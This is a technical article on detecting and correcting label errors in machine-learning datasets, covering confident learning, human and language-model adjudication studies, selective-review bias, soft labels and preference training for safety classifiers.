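Agreement improved in all six cases, but false alarms increased in three. Beaver's false alarms rose nearly fivefold on the first collection. That increase might be acceptable for a chatbot used by children but not for one used by crime novelists.

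The classifier's internal activity contained information that its confidence score did not. Probes given only the confidence score improved overall agreement by a similar amount in many cases, but they caught far fewer of the missed violations because the classifier had confidently labelled many of them safe. The odds rule would have the same problem if it relied on confidence alone. But reading internal activity requires direct access to the classifier, which a company that uses one through an online service usually doesn't have.

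Sandoval and Topcu also used the probes to detect changes in incoming messages. They gradually added a category of harmful content that the probes had not seen in training, and repeated this ten times for each of ten categories. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category made up about 11.5% of messages. It also raised 14 false alarms in 90 runs without any added content. Nobody designed the added messages to fool the probes, so these results don't show how well the monitor would work against an attacker who knew about it.

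Most of the labels in the study came from a language model, GPT-5-Nano, which applied the written policy. It agreed with the human labels on 92% of items in the first collection and 93% in the second. When Sandoval and Topcu scored the results against the human labels, they found that correction had lowered agreement in two of the six combinations. The classifiers in those two had already matched the human labels better than GPT-5-Nano did, and the probes had learned to reproduce GPT-5-Nano's judgements.

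## What happened when disputed labels were re-examined

The odds rule estimates how likely a disputed label is to be wrong, but someone has to re-examine the input to find out. Several teams have had people re-examine inputs where a model contradicted the label. In one 2026 study, reviewers sided with two models against the label in 24 of 26 cases on one dataset and in 1 of 15 on another. The results depend on how the original labels were made, and probably also on what the reviewers could see.

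### Finding suspect labels with confident learning

Checking every label that differs from the classifier's top class works badly if the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, because it will then produce too many false suspicions in favour of the classes it is overconfident about. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a method that corrects for this:

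1. Split the data into four parts, train a classifier on three and score the fourth. Repeat until every input has probabilities from a classifier that didn't train on its label.
2. For each class, take the inputs that carry its label and average the probabilities the classifier gives that class. The average is the class's threshold.
3. Count an input labelled A as a likely B if its probability for B reaches B's threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, choose the most probable of those classes. If it reaches none, leave it out.
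4. Scale the counts to match the number of inputs with each label, which gives an estimated number of errors for every pair of classes.
5. Rank the inputs by the probability of their label minus the highest probability of any other class. Flag the lowest-ranked ones, up to the estimated number of errors.

Suppose photographs labelled "dog" get an average "dog" probability of 0.9, and photographs labelled "wolf" get an average "wolf" probability of 0.6. A photograph labelled "dog" with a "wolf" probability of 0.65 is flagged as a likely wolf because it exceeds the 0.6 average, but one labelled "wolf" with a "dog" probability of 0.65 isn't flagged as a likely dog because it falls below the 0.9 average. Comparing each label with the classifier's most probable class would have flagged both photographs.

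Suppose also that 1,000 photographs are labelled "dog". Of these, 600 reach the "dog" threshold, 30 count as likely wolves and 370 reach no threshold. Scaling the 630 counted photographs up to 1,000 gives an estimate of 30/630 × 1,000, or about 48 wolves labelled "dog".

The pair counts can also expose problems with the classes themselves. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the method estimated that 645 images of missiles had the label "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so neither label is really wrong. ImageNet also turned out to have two classes for the same kind of swimsuit.

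Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove that under certain conditions the method finds label errors exactly. One is that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on the true class, so that a labeller is as likely to call a wolf a dog in a clear photograph as in a blurred one. Another is that the classifier's probabilities, even if inaccurate, stay on the correct side of each threshold.

Contested inputs break the first condition, because labellers make more mistakes on hard inputs, and adversarial inputs break the second. If somebody alters a photograph of a wolf until the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.98, and a labeller correctly writes "wolf", confident learning will flag the correct label as an error. The original method removes flagged inputs before training, so it would discard an example that could help correct the classifier. When a dataset may contain attacks, people should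 check flagged labels before removing them.

### What people found in the flagged labels

In their later study of ten test sets, Northcutt and colleagues did have people check. They used confident learning to choose which labels to show the five online workers, and counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five said that the input showed the labelled class. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged labels as errors, but the rate varied widely:

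| Test set | Labels flagged | Confirmed as errors | Majority chose the classifier's class instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 275 | 54 (20%) | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2,235 | 585 (26%) | 318 |
| ImageNet photographs | 5,440 | 2,916 (54%) | 1,428 |
| IMDB film reviews | 1,310 | 725 (55%) | 173 |
| 20 Newsgroups messages | 93 | 82 (88%) | 22 |

Replacing every flagged CIFAR-10 label with the classifier's class would have corrected 18 labels and made more than 200 correct labels wrong. Even on ImageNet, only about a quarter of the flagged photographs clearly belonged to the class the classifier suggested. Of the other confirmed errors there, 597 photographs showed both classes, 293 showed neither, and no answer got a majority for 598.

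"Error" is a loose description of the last group, the examples with no majority. On the film reviews, 552 of the 725 confirmed errors were in this group, so many of them may be reviews that people read in different ways. If only examples with a majority for the classifier's class counted as errors, the error rate on ImageNet would be 2.9% instead of 5.8%.

The estimates are also too low in one respect, because nobody checked the labels that the method hadn't flagged. Northcutt and colleagues therefore describe their average error rate of 3.3% as a minimum. The missed errors are hard to count, and they may include the ones that matter to people. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that on CIFAR-10 the errors found by confident learning matched poorly with the errors people recognised.

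The workers' corrections weren't always right either. In two photographs, one of part of an old sewing machine and one of a runway seen from inside a cockpit, the classifier's prediction differed from a correct label because the view of the object was unusual. Northcutt and colleagues found that corrections were occasionally wrong even when all five workers agreed on them.

They also tested how the corrections affected comparisons between classifiers. On the test images with wrong labels, larger networks matched the original labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often, apparently because they had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes. This didn't change the ranking of classifiers on the full test sets, where such images were rare. But it suggests that a more powerful classifier may be worse at exposing systematic label errors.

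### Two early expert reviews

By 2022 the best classifiers were more than 97% accurate on a version of ImageNet that accepts several correct labels per photograph. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (*When does dough become a bagel?*, 2022) reviewed every remaining mistake that a few of these classifiers made. They judged that nearly half were not mistakes, because the classifier had given a valid label for something in the picture. Another 40% were obviously wrong to them. From these they selected 68 photographs that a good classifier should label almost perfectly. The best classifiers of 2022 still did badly on this set.

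Re-examining disputed labels helps separate a classifier's real weaknesses from faults in the test. But a review limited to recorded mistakes can only raise the score, because any wrong answer that matches a wrong label still counts as correct.

An earlier medical study, *HAMLET* (Deiss, Biswal and colleagues, 2018), shows the same problem more clearly. It trained a classifier to recognise seizures and similar patterns in 16-second recordings of brain activity. The classifier then picked out recordings whose existing labels it contradicted with high confidence, and an expert relabelled them. The expert could see similar recordings that the classifier had used as references, along with their labels. Deiss and colleagues included these to make the expert less likely to ignore the classifier's suggestion.

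The expert re-examined 837 of 20,000 recordings, which the system had selected because the classifier and the label disagreed. The classifier's accuracy on the re-examined part of the test set therefore started at only 7%, and it rose to 69% after relabelling and further training. Accuracy on the full test set rose only from 39.4% to 40.8%. The reported percentages fit a re-examined group of 128 test recordings. If that number is right, accuracy on the remaining recordings fell slightly, from about 40.4% to 39.8%. Nearly all of the improvement was therefore closer agreement between the classifier and the labels it had prompted the expert to change.

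In a comparison of three selection rules, the expert accepted 91% to 94% of the classifier's suggested label changes. The old labels may have been very poor, which is plausible for recordings that experts often dispute. But the classifier matched only 39% of the labels for new patients, and the expert saw its evidence before deciding. Only a second expert who didn't see the suggestions could show how many of the changes were corrections.

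### When two language models contradict the label

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) used two language models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to re-examine labels on summaries of news articles. Each label records whether a summary contains a hallucination, meaning a claim that the article doesn't support. Each model gave a reason for its answer and quoted the unsupported phrase if it found a hallucination.

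The study covered 235 summaries from a dataset called QAGS-C and 1,600 from another called SummEval. Whenever the two models and the label didn't all agree, the case was eligible for review by two adjudicators. They reviewed all 41 such cases from QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 from SummEval. They upheld the dissenting model or models at these rates:

| Who contradicted the label | QAGS-C | SummEval |
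|---|---|---|
| Both models | 15 of 21 (71%) | 55 of 63 (87%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 6 of 8 (75%) | 20 of 27 (74%) |
| GPT-5 Mini alone | 1 of 12 (8%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |

On QAGS-C, Gemini did about as well alone as the two models did together, so agreement between models can't fully explain why challenges from GPT-5 Mini alone seemed less credible.

Whether a model quoted a phrase as unsupported explains the results better. At least one model did so in 101 of the 141 cases, and the adjudicators found a hallucination in 94 of them. In the other 40, neither model quoted anything, and the adjudicators found a hallucination in 13. GPT-5 Mini did badly when it objected alone because in 19 of those 22 cases it judged the summary sound, while Gemini had quoted a phrase as unsupported.

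A quoted phrase is easy to check against the article, so it may have helped the adjudicators notice real errors the original labellers had missed. It may also have led them to count harmless paraphrases as errors. The study can't separate these effects, because the adjudicators always saw the original label and both models' reasons.

The two adjudicators were also the paper's first and last authors, and they applied their own definitions of hallucination. They worked independently at first and agreed on 88% of the QAGS-C cases and 83% of the SummEval cases. If discussion didn't settle a disagreement, they took a vote that counted each adjudicator's label, the original label and the two models' labels. The models' labels could therefore affect whether those same labels were judged correct.

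With the new labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%. Atasoy and colleagues replaced only disputed labels and assumed that any label both models agreed with was correct. For SummEval, they also assumed that the 142 unreviewed disputes would have had the same mix of outcomes as the first 100. The new scores may be closer to the truth than the old ones, but they are probably too high.

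### Errors that the first labellers missed

People reading a long text can easily overlook a wrong claim among many correct ones. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) measured how often this happens with chatbot answers to medical questions. They divided the answers into short sections, and medical professionals, students and AI researchers marked the sections they thought contained errors. The analysis covered 1,741 sections that made factual claims and had at least two labellers. These first-pass labellers disagreed on 402 sections and unanimously reported an error in only six.

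GPT-5 also looked for errors as a machine rater. Cecil and Freedman collected 834 sections for adjudication: the 402 disputed ones, 389 that only the machine rater had flagged, and a few others, mostly sections where everyone had missed an error the researchers had planted. Medical experts and, separately, professional fact-checkers adjudicated these sections.

The apparent quality of both the labellers and the machine rater depended heavily on which labels the researchers treated as correct:

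| Labels treated as correct | Errors found by a first-pass labeller | Errors found by the machine rater | Machine rater's flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous first-pass labels only | all, by definition | 83% (5 of 6) | 2% |
| With the medical experts' decisions | 21% | 71% | 90% |
| With the fact-checkers' decisions | 20% | 80% | 90% |

After adjudication, nine in ten of the machine rater's warnings appear correct, though the same warnings are almost useless when judged by the unanimous labels. The rater still missed between 20% and 29% of the confirmed errors, including some that people had found, so it can't replace the labellers.

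These rates come from a pool that the labellers and the machine rater helped to create, so an error that none of them noticed would not appear in the table unless the researchers had planted it. When Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 again, or used Gemini instead, the new runs scored lower on both measures, partly because no adjudicator had reviewed the new findings. They still found far more of the confirmed errors than an individual labeller did.

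Some of the missed errors were also outside the original task. The first-pass instructions were not to verify references, but adjudicators could count a nonexistent publication as an error. Cecil and Freedman don't think this explains all the missed errors. The medical experts reported a major error in 35% of judgments when they first looked at a section, before reading anyone's comments.

The adjudicators weren't a reliable final authority either. On 114 sections that two medical experts reviewed, they agreed 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05, barely above chance. Alpha was this low because the experts reported an error in 89% of these judgments, and two people who said "error" at random that often would agree on about 80% of sections. From the counts, the fact-checkers' agreement was 67% and their alpha was about 0.15. Adjudicators saw only sections with some sign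 of an error, which were unusually difficult, so they might agree more on ordinary sections.

Cecil and Freedman applied the same method to MedExpert, a dataset of chatbot answers on pregnancy and mental health. When the machine rater flagged a section that the original annotators had passed, the medical experts confirmed an error 78% of the time. One error was a claim about how much vaginal bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, which could harm a patient who relied on it. Others concerned minor points, such as the use of stirrups during the procedure. Because the experts used a broader idea of error than MedExpert does, Cecil and Freedman say their results are not an audit of that dataset.

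### Adjudication without seeing the labels

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, hid both the labels and the models' answers from the reviewer. They were comparing JEV, a commercial service that returns a class and probabilities but no explanation, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Two of their three datasets, RewardBench and JudgeBench, contain pairs of responses and label the better one. The third, HaluEval, labels whether a piece of evidence supports each answer.

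From 990 items, the researchers took all 163 on which at least one model contradicted the label, and added 20 controls on which both models matched it. A member of the team reviewed all 183 without knowing which were controls. The researchers also randomised the order of the paired responses and allowed answers such as "both acceptable" and "cannot determine", which appear here as unclear:

| Dataset | Models disagreed: GPT-6 right, JEV right, unclear | Both contradicted the label: models right, label right, unclear | Controls: label confirmed |
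|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 17, 5, 7 | 5, 4, 5 | 7 of 7 |
| JudgeBench | 57, 1, 11 | 1, 4, 10 | 5 of 7 |
| HaluEval | 8, 2, 0 | 24, 1, 1 | 6 of 6 |

On HaluEval, when both models contradicted the label, the reviewers almost always sided with the models. Most of the wrong labels were on answers marked as hallucinations even though the evidence supported them. The reviewers hadn't seen any model's reasons, so anchoring can't explain this result. The high rates that Atasoy and colleagues report need not come from anchoring either.

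On JudgeBench, by contrast, two models both disagreeing with the label was poor evidence that the label was wrong. Ten of those 15 cases were unclear, often because both responses were acceptable, which looks more like label variation than error. A team that had learned from HaluEval to trust two models over the label would have replaced JudgeBench labels that were not clearly wrong.

Correcting the labels also changed which model looked better. On the 240 HaluEval answers in the review, JEV scored 87.5% and GPT-6 86.7% against the original labels. When the reviewers' clear decisions replaced those labels, JEV scored 95.8% and GPT-6 98.3%.

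The blinding makes these results more convincing than the earlier ones, but the study has other weaknesses. The researchers used a language model in place of the second human reviewer they had planned. The model's labels differed from the first reviewer's on 39 items, and one of the paper's authors, who had already seen the aggregate results, decided those. On RewardBench, the reviewer's and the model's labels matched on only 58% of the items, so the labels there seem to depend a good deal on who judges.

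The controls were a good idea, but 20 are too few. On 827 of the 990 items, both models agreed with the label. If one in ten of those labels were wrong, a random sample of 20 would still contain no wrong label about 12% of the time.

### Faulty answer keys

Wrong reference answers also affect tests that a program marks. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), the research institute Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of all problems in FrontierMath, its collection of difficult mathematics problems. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks that automated tests mark as solved or unsolved. It chose those tasks, about a quarter of the set, because models often failed them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected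 correct solutions. Because of how OpenAI chose the tasks, that percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, and an audit of failures can't find tests that accept wrong solutions.

### How selective review distorts the result

Reviewing only the inputs where the classifier and the label disagree is efficient because errors are easiest to find there. It causes problems when a team then treats the partly corrected dataset as fully correct. Suppose a two-class test has 1,000 inputs, and the classifier is right on 900 of them. The labels are wrong on 50, and on 30 of those the classifier makes the same mistake, perhaps because it learned from the same labellers.

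The classifier and the labels disagree on 90 of the 1,000 inputs, so the classifier scores 91.0%. Only the label is wrong on 20 of these 90 inputs, and only the classifier is wrong on the other 70. A perfect review of all 90 corrects the 20 wrong labels and raises the score to 93.0%. The true accuracy is 90%, because the classifier also agrees with 30 wrong labels that the review does not cover.

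The same review puts a competing classifier at a disadvantage. Suppose this classifier is also right on 900 inputs, including those 30, and makes none of the first classifier's mistakes. The uncorrected labels count its 30 correct answers as errors, so it scores 87.0%. The review has created a six-point gap between two equally accurate classifiers.

Showing reviewers the classifier's reasons can add to this through anchoring, in which an answer people see first pulls their own judgment towards it. If anchoring leads reviewers to accept 14 of the classifier's 70 wrong answers, the first classifier's score rises to 94.4%, and the labels contain 14 new errors. Retraining on those labels would teach the classifier to repeat those mistakes.

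None of the studies above measured anchoring by randomly showing the reasons to some reviewers and hiding them from others. Cecil and Freedman came closest, because their medical experts judged each section before reading the comments and revised their judgments afterward. Some experts who had first seen no error reported one after reading the comments. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a comment could be compelling but wrong.

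### A review that avoids these biases

To find errors that the classifier and the label share, a team can review a random sample of the inputs on which they agree. The sample has to be large enough to estimate a low error rate. Suppose a two-class dataset has 10,000 inputs, with 600 disagreements and 9,400 agreements, and a team reviews all 600 disagreements and a random 400 of the agreements. They find that the label is wrong in 240 of the disagreements and eight of the sampled agreements.

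Eight of the 400 sampled labels (2%) were wrong, which implies about 188 wrong labels among the 9,400 cases where the classifier and label agreed, with a 95% interval from roughly 80 to 370. Reviewing only the disagreements would have missed something like 44% of the label errors and raised the classifier's measured accuracy from 94.0% to 96.4%. The best estimate is 94.5% after accounting for cases where the classifier and label were both wrong.

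The team should mix inputs where the classifier and the original label agree with inputs where they disagree, and hide the original label, the classifier's answer and the reason for selecting each input. If reviewers know that every case is disputed, they may expect to find errors. They also need an option for inputs with several defensible labels or none, so that they don't mistake label variation for error. At least two people should judge each input independently, preferably people who didn't build the classifier.

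However, if a first-pass labeller misses four-fifths of the errors in a medical answer, a blind reviewer may miss them too. A sensible compromise is to record a blind judgment first, then reveal the label and the classifier's reasons and ask for a second judgment. Comparing the two shows how often the reasons changed a reviewer's mind, and another reviewer can check those changes against an outside source. The team could also highlight the suspicious sentence from the start without saying what is wrong with it, as long as it also highlights randomly chosen sentences in the sampled cases where the label and classifier agree.

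To compare several classifiers, the team should collect the disagreements from all of them before the review begins. A classifier added later will need its own disagreements reviewed, or it will lose points for label errors that the earlier review missed. It also needs a new random sample of agreements, because its mistakes may match different wrong labels.

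## How corrected labels enter training

A reviewer's decision affects a classifier only through the loss function. A team can encode the decision by replacing the old label, spreading the target probability over several classes, giving the example more weight, marking one of two answers as better, or adding a written reason. The choice of method matters most when the reviewers disagreed.

### Hard and soft targets

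Suppose ten people read a message and seven call it harmful. If the classifier gives "harmful" a probability of *q* and the target is *t*, the cross-entropy is:

loss = −*t* ln *q* − (1 − *t*) ln(1 − *q*)

With a hard target, the majority label sets *t* to 1 and the second term disappears. With a soft target, *t* is 0.7. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the classifier's raw score for "harmful" (its log-odds) increases, and it works out to *q* − *t* in both cases:

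| Classifier's probability of "harmful" | Loss, hard target | Loss, soft target | Gradient, hard target | Gradient, soft target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.61 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.76 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 | −0.01 | +0.29 |

A negative gradient means training raises the score. If the classifier already gives "harmful" 0.7, the hard target still raises the score, and enough repeated training would take it close to 1. The soft target leaves it at 0.7 and lowers it if it goes higher. The soft loss also never falls below 0.61, so a team can't compare losses between runs with soft targets and runs with hard ones.

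Training can also use the ten votes one at a time, which helps when the training software accepts only one label per example. When the classifier outputs 0.7, each "harmful" vote has a gradient of −0.3 and each "harmless" vote has a gradient of +0.7. The gradients from the seven "harmful" and three "harmless" votes add up to zero, so the average effect is the same as with the soft target, but individual steps are noisier.

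A hard replacement makes sense when review has clearly exposed a label error, but if the replacement is wrong, the mistake may spread to other inputs. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) compares crowdworkers' wrong labels on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels that a program assigned. If a classifier has only memorised a photograph's wrong label, it won't give that label when the photograph is left out of its training data. If classifiers trained without the photograph still make the same mistake, they must have learned it from other examples. Classifiers learned more of the human errors this way than the program's errors. A reviewer who consistently misreads a policy may therefore do more damage than one who occasionally clicks the wrong button.

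### Training on the spread of human labels

The best-known test of soft labels from people is *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 labels for the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10, about 51 per photograph, and called the result CIFAR-10H. They then trained eight kinds of network on these photographs, once with the usual hard labels and once with the proportion of human labels in each category for each photograph.

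The soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 photographs. On a set of less typical pictures, such as gazelles that counted as "deer", accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The networks also became much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

The gain in robustness was much weaker than the title suggests. Peterson and colleagues first used an attack that changes every pixel in a single step. Under this attack, average accuracy was 20.8% with hard labels and 24.5% with soft ones. Soft labels improved accuracy in five networks, reduced it in two and made no difference in one. Under an attack that takes many small steps, accuracy fell to 0% with hard labels and 1% with soft ones.

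They emphasise that the loss after an attack was much lower with soft labels. But a classifier can have a lower loss without resisting the attack. The loss is 3.9 if it gives the correct class a probability of 0.02 and 2.3 if it gives 0.10, yet it may choose the wrong class both times. A network that has learned to be less confident will tend to have a lower loss when it is wrong.

A later experiment supports this explanation. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022), Collins, Bhatt and Weller changed the labels on 900 training photographs and kept hard labels on the rest. After the single-step attack, the loss was 15.5 with hard labels throughout, 8.8 with CIFAR-10H labels on the 900, and 10.2 when the 900 had uniform labels, which carry no information about the picture. Most of the apparent benefit may therefore come from lower confidence. However, the 95%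 intervals overlap, and the researchers found their results under the multi-step attack too unstable to use.

The evidence that the content of the labels matters is stronger for unattacked photographs. Peterson and colleagues compared CIFAR-10H, which has a separate soft label for each photograph, with labels that were the same for every photograph in a class, such as all cats. For one network, VGG, the cross-entropy against held-out human labels was 0.54 with hard labels, 0.42 with one soft label per class and 0.34 with one per photograph.

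Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, retested CIFAR-10H with ten training runs per method. Drawing a fresh human label for each photograph on every pass through the data worked as well as using the full soft label:

| Training target | Cross-entropy against human labels | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.728 | 85.7% | 7.0% |
| Soft label | 0.510 | 86.9% | 1.9% |
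| One human label, redrawn on every pass | 0.505 | 87.0% | 1.9% |

The researchers had to redraw the labels often. When they kept each drawn label for 50 passes, the cross-entropy rose to 0.669, presumably because the network had time to learn individual votes.

Few teams can afford 50 labels per input, so Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also tried smaller numbers. With five labels per photograph, the cross-entropy was 0.586 for soft labels and 0.560 for labels drawn one at a time. Five votes can't represent a 70–30 split, and the noise added by drawing labels one at a time may keep the network from fitting the rough proportions too closely. Drawing labels one at a time did better at every number of labels they tried, but they did only five runs for each. The soft-label result got worse when they went from 25 labels to 50, which suggests that chance variation was about as large as the differences they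 measured.

Another way to reduce the number of labellers needed is to collect more information from each one. Collins and colleagues asked people for the most likely class and its probability, optionally a second class, and any classes they could rule out. Six such labels per photograph worked about as well as 51 ordinary ones. However, they took more time in total, 192 seconds per photograph instead of 92, because each label took about 32 seconds instead of 1.8. The method seems most useful where qualified labellers are scarce.

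A team can also collect extra labels only where people are likely to disagree. *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (2022) reports that CIFAR-10H labels put, on average, 5% of their probability outside the most popular class. Peterson and colleagues found most of the uncertainty in about 30% of the photographs. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* reports that the errors of both ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers tend to fall on photographs with uncertain labels.

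A team can use soft labels alongside adversarial training, but not as a substitute for it. *Soften to Defend* (2024) describes adversarial training with soft labels derived from the network's own predictions, and reports better accuracy under AutoAttack. It does not test whether human soft labels would help in the same way.

### Weights, preferences and reasons

A weight multiplies an example's loss. An adjudicated correction with a weight of 3 affects the average gradient as much as three copies of the example would. A doubtful label might get a weight of 0.5.

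In *Misclassification-Aware Robust Learning from Multiple Human Labelers*, Wang, Ma and colleagues train a network with a penalty for answering differently on an input and its attacked version. They weight this penalty by the estimated probability that the network misclassifies the input, judged against a "true" label inferred from several workers. On one dataset, average accuracy under four attacks rose to 48.2%, from 45.3% with the best earlier method. The short paper gives no intervals. One risk is that when the inferred label is wrong, the method treats a correct answer as a misclassification and gives its penalty a large weight.

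A preference pair consists of a better and a worse answer to the same input. For a classifier that outputs only "harmful" or "safe", a preference between the two provides no more information than a hard label. Pairs become useful when the classifier is a language model that writes an interpretation of the message before its label, because two answers can then also differ in their interpretations.

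Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way to train on such pairs. For each answer, let *r* be the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. With σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*), the loss is:

loss = −ln σ(β × [*r*(better) − *r*(worse)])

At the start both values of *r* are zero, so the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the better answer's probability and halves the worse one's, the values of *r* differ by ln 4, and with β = 0.3 the loss falls to 0.51. The frozen copy makes the loss depend on how the model's preferences have changed, whatever probabilities it started with.

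A written reason can become part of the text that a language model learns to produce. The model then must predict every word of the reason as well as the label. In a 15-word target, the label may be a single word, so most of the loss can depend on how well the model predicts the reason.

### Relabelled safety prompts

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, tried most of these forms on AIMS, a small collection of difficult prompts. To build it, they trained three small classifiers on a tenth of WildGuardMix, an existing set of prompts with safety labels, and used them to score the rest. They then chose prompts with an average harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65. About 70% of the chosen prompts were labeled adversarial in the original data.

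Six university students labelled the prompts without seeing the original labels. They gave each prompt one of four levels of harm and wrote a sentence about what the user was trying to get. In one prompt, for example, the user told a long story about a dystopian sharpshooter but only asked for help with aiming in a video game. The researchers kept 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts and reduced the four levels to "safe" and "harmful".

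The new labels matched the original ones on about 72% of prompts. People changed the label from safe to harmful on 15.2% of prompts and from harmful to safe on 12.3%. Changes from safe to harmful were more common among adversarial prompts (18.7%) than among the others (7.0%), as one would expect if disguises had caused some harmful prompts to be labeled safe originally.

But the students also disagreed with each other. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect, was 0.55. If they used the two labels about equally often, any two students disagreed on about 22% of prompts. The new labels differed from the original ones on 28%, which is not much higher, so many of those differences probably reflect hard prompts rather than faulty original labels.

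#### Results by training method

The researchers used AIMS to train three language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B. They tried four methods, though not all of them on every model:

- fine-tuning, in which the model learned to write the human description of the user's intent, followed by the label;
- DPO, in which the human answer was the better one and the worse one was the model's own answer, with an intent that either led to the wrong label or misdescribed the user's goal;
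- distillation, in which a larger model saw the human label and intent and wrote out reasoning for the smaller model to imitate;
- reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and training favoured those with higher rewards.

In one version of the reinforcement learning, the reward depended on the format and the label. In the other, it also depended on whether a machine rater thought that the model's description of the intent matched the human one. The table gives the main results, which are for Llama and Gemma, as F1 scores for harmful prompts on five benchmarks, with a maximum of 1:

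| Model and training | WildGuardTest | XSTest | Aegis 2.0 | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 0.762 | 0.904 | 0.800 | 0.516 | 0.761 | 0.749 |
| Llama, fine-tuning | 0.856 | 0.908 | 0.803 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.792 |
| Llama, DPO on wrong labels | 0.856 | 0.884 | 0.824 | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.812 |
| Llama, DPO on wrong intents | 0.851 | 0.909 | 0.814 | 0.708 | 0.766 | 0.809 |
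| Llama, reward for label | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.833 | 0.685 | 0.798 | 0.818 |
| Llama, reward for label and intent | 0.863 | 0.958 | 0.808 | 0.743 | 0.809 | 0.836 |
| Gemma, untrained | 0.853 | 0.902 | 0.820 | 0.644 | 0.793 | 0.802 |
| Gemma, fine-tuning | 0.857 | 0.884 | 0.811 | 0.727 | 0.761 | 0.808 |
| Gemma, distillation | 0.876 | 0.936 | 0.805 | 0.702 | 0.792 | 0.822 |

For comparison, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.815 without special training, and the best dedicated safety classifier in the study averaged 0.809. So a few thousand minutes of student work turned a fairly small model into a competitive classifier.

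The DPO results in the table are better than a typical run's. The researchers trained each version ten times, with a different set of worse answers each time, and reported the run that did best on separate validation data. Across all ten runs, the average was 0.795 for DPO on wrong labels and 0.786 for DPO on wrong intents. Plain fine-tuning had already reached 0.792, so a typical DPO run made little difference.

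The reward for intent has better support. It raised the average from 0.818 (95% interval 0.807 to 0.830) to 0.836 (0.824 to 0.847). But the intervals account only for the choice of test prompts, and scores also varied between DPO training runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. The machine rater was also fallible. It agreed with a human expert on 74% of decisions about whether an intent was bad enough to reject, while two people agreed on 80%.

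#### What the new labels contributed

Comparing a trained model with an untrained one doesn't show whether relabelling helped, since training on the same prompts with their original labels might have worked as well. Ferrao and colleagues tested this for distillation by changing only the labels and keeping the prompts, both models and the training procedure the same. The average F1 was 0.800 with the original labels, 0.811 with the human labels, and 0.822 with the human labels and intents.

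The improvement due to relabelling is therefore about 0.011. The matching final score suggests that the model in this comparison was Gemma. If so, training on the original labels produced no improvement on average, since untrained Gemma scored 0.802. The direction of the result is encouraging, but the difference is about as large as the variation between DPO runs, and the paper reports no repeats. There was no original-label control for fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning. The researchers also did not train on 1,275 randomly chosen prompts, which would have shown whether selecting the hard ones was worthwhile.

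The written intents may have mattered more than the labels. On the two validation sets, Llama scored 0.668 after fine-tuning on labels alone and 0.750 after fine-tuning on intents and labels. The researchers also chose the learning rate using those sets, but they did so for both versions, so this shouldn't explain the 0.08 gap.

The distillation runs are less convincing on this point. The researchers paired each of four larger models with each of three smaller ones, and for each of the 12 pairs they tried reasoning without intents, with machine-written intents and with human-written intents. A version with intents performed best in nine of the 12 pairs, but chance alone would produce about eight, since two of the three versions had intents.

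Some of the remaining errors suggest that a good description of the input helps only if the model learns to base its label on it. For example, one user asked whether the chatbot was allowed to give instructions about illegal activities. The fine-tuned model correctly described this as a question about such instructions but labelled it harmful. The model trained with both rewards wrote almost the same description and labelled it safe.

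### Forgetting

Retraining on corrected examples can also undo earlier training. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues observed this in a small network that reads handwritten digits (*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, 2023). They used Tramèr and colleagues' program to make 500 invariance examples, which are altered digits that people may read differently from the originals. They then retrained the network on these digits, using either the original image's label or the label that most of ten people chose.

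The researchers tested the networks on ordinary digits, on sensitivity examples (attacked digits that people still read correctly) and on invariance examples that Tramèr and colleagues had made by hand:

| Training | Ordinary digits | Sensitivity examples | Invariance examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then invariance examples with starting labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
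| Adversarial, then invariance examples with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
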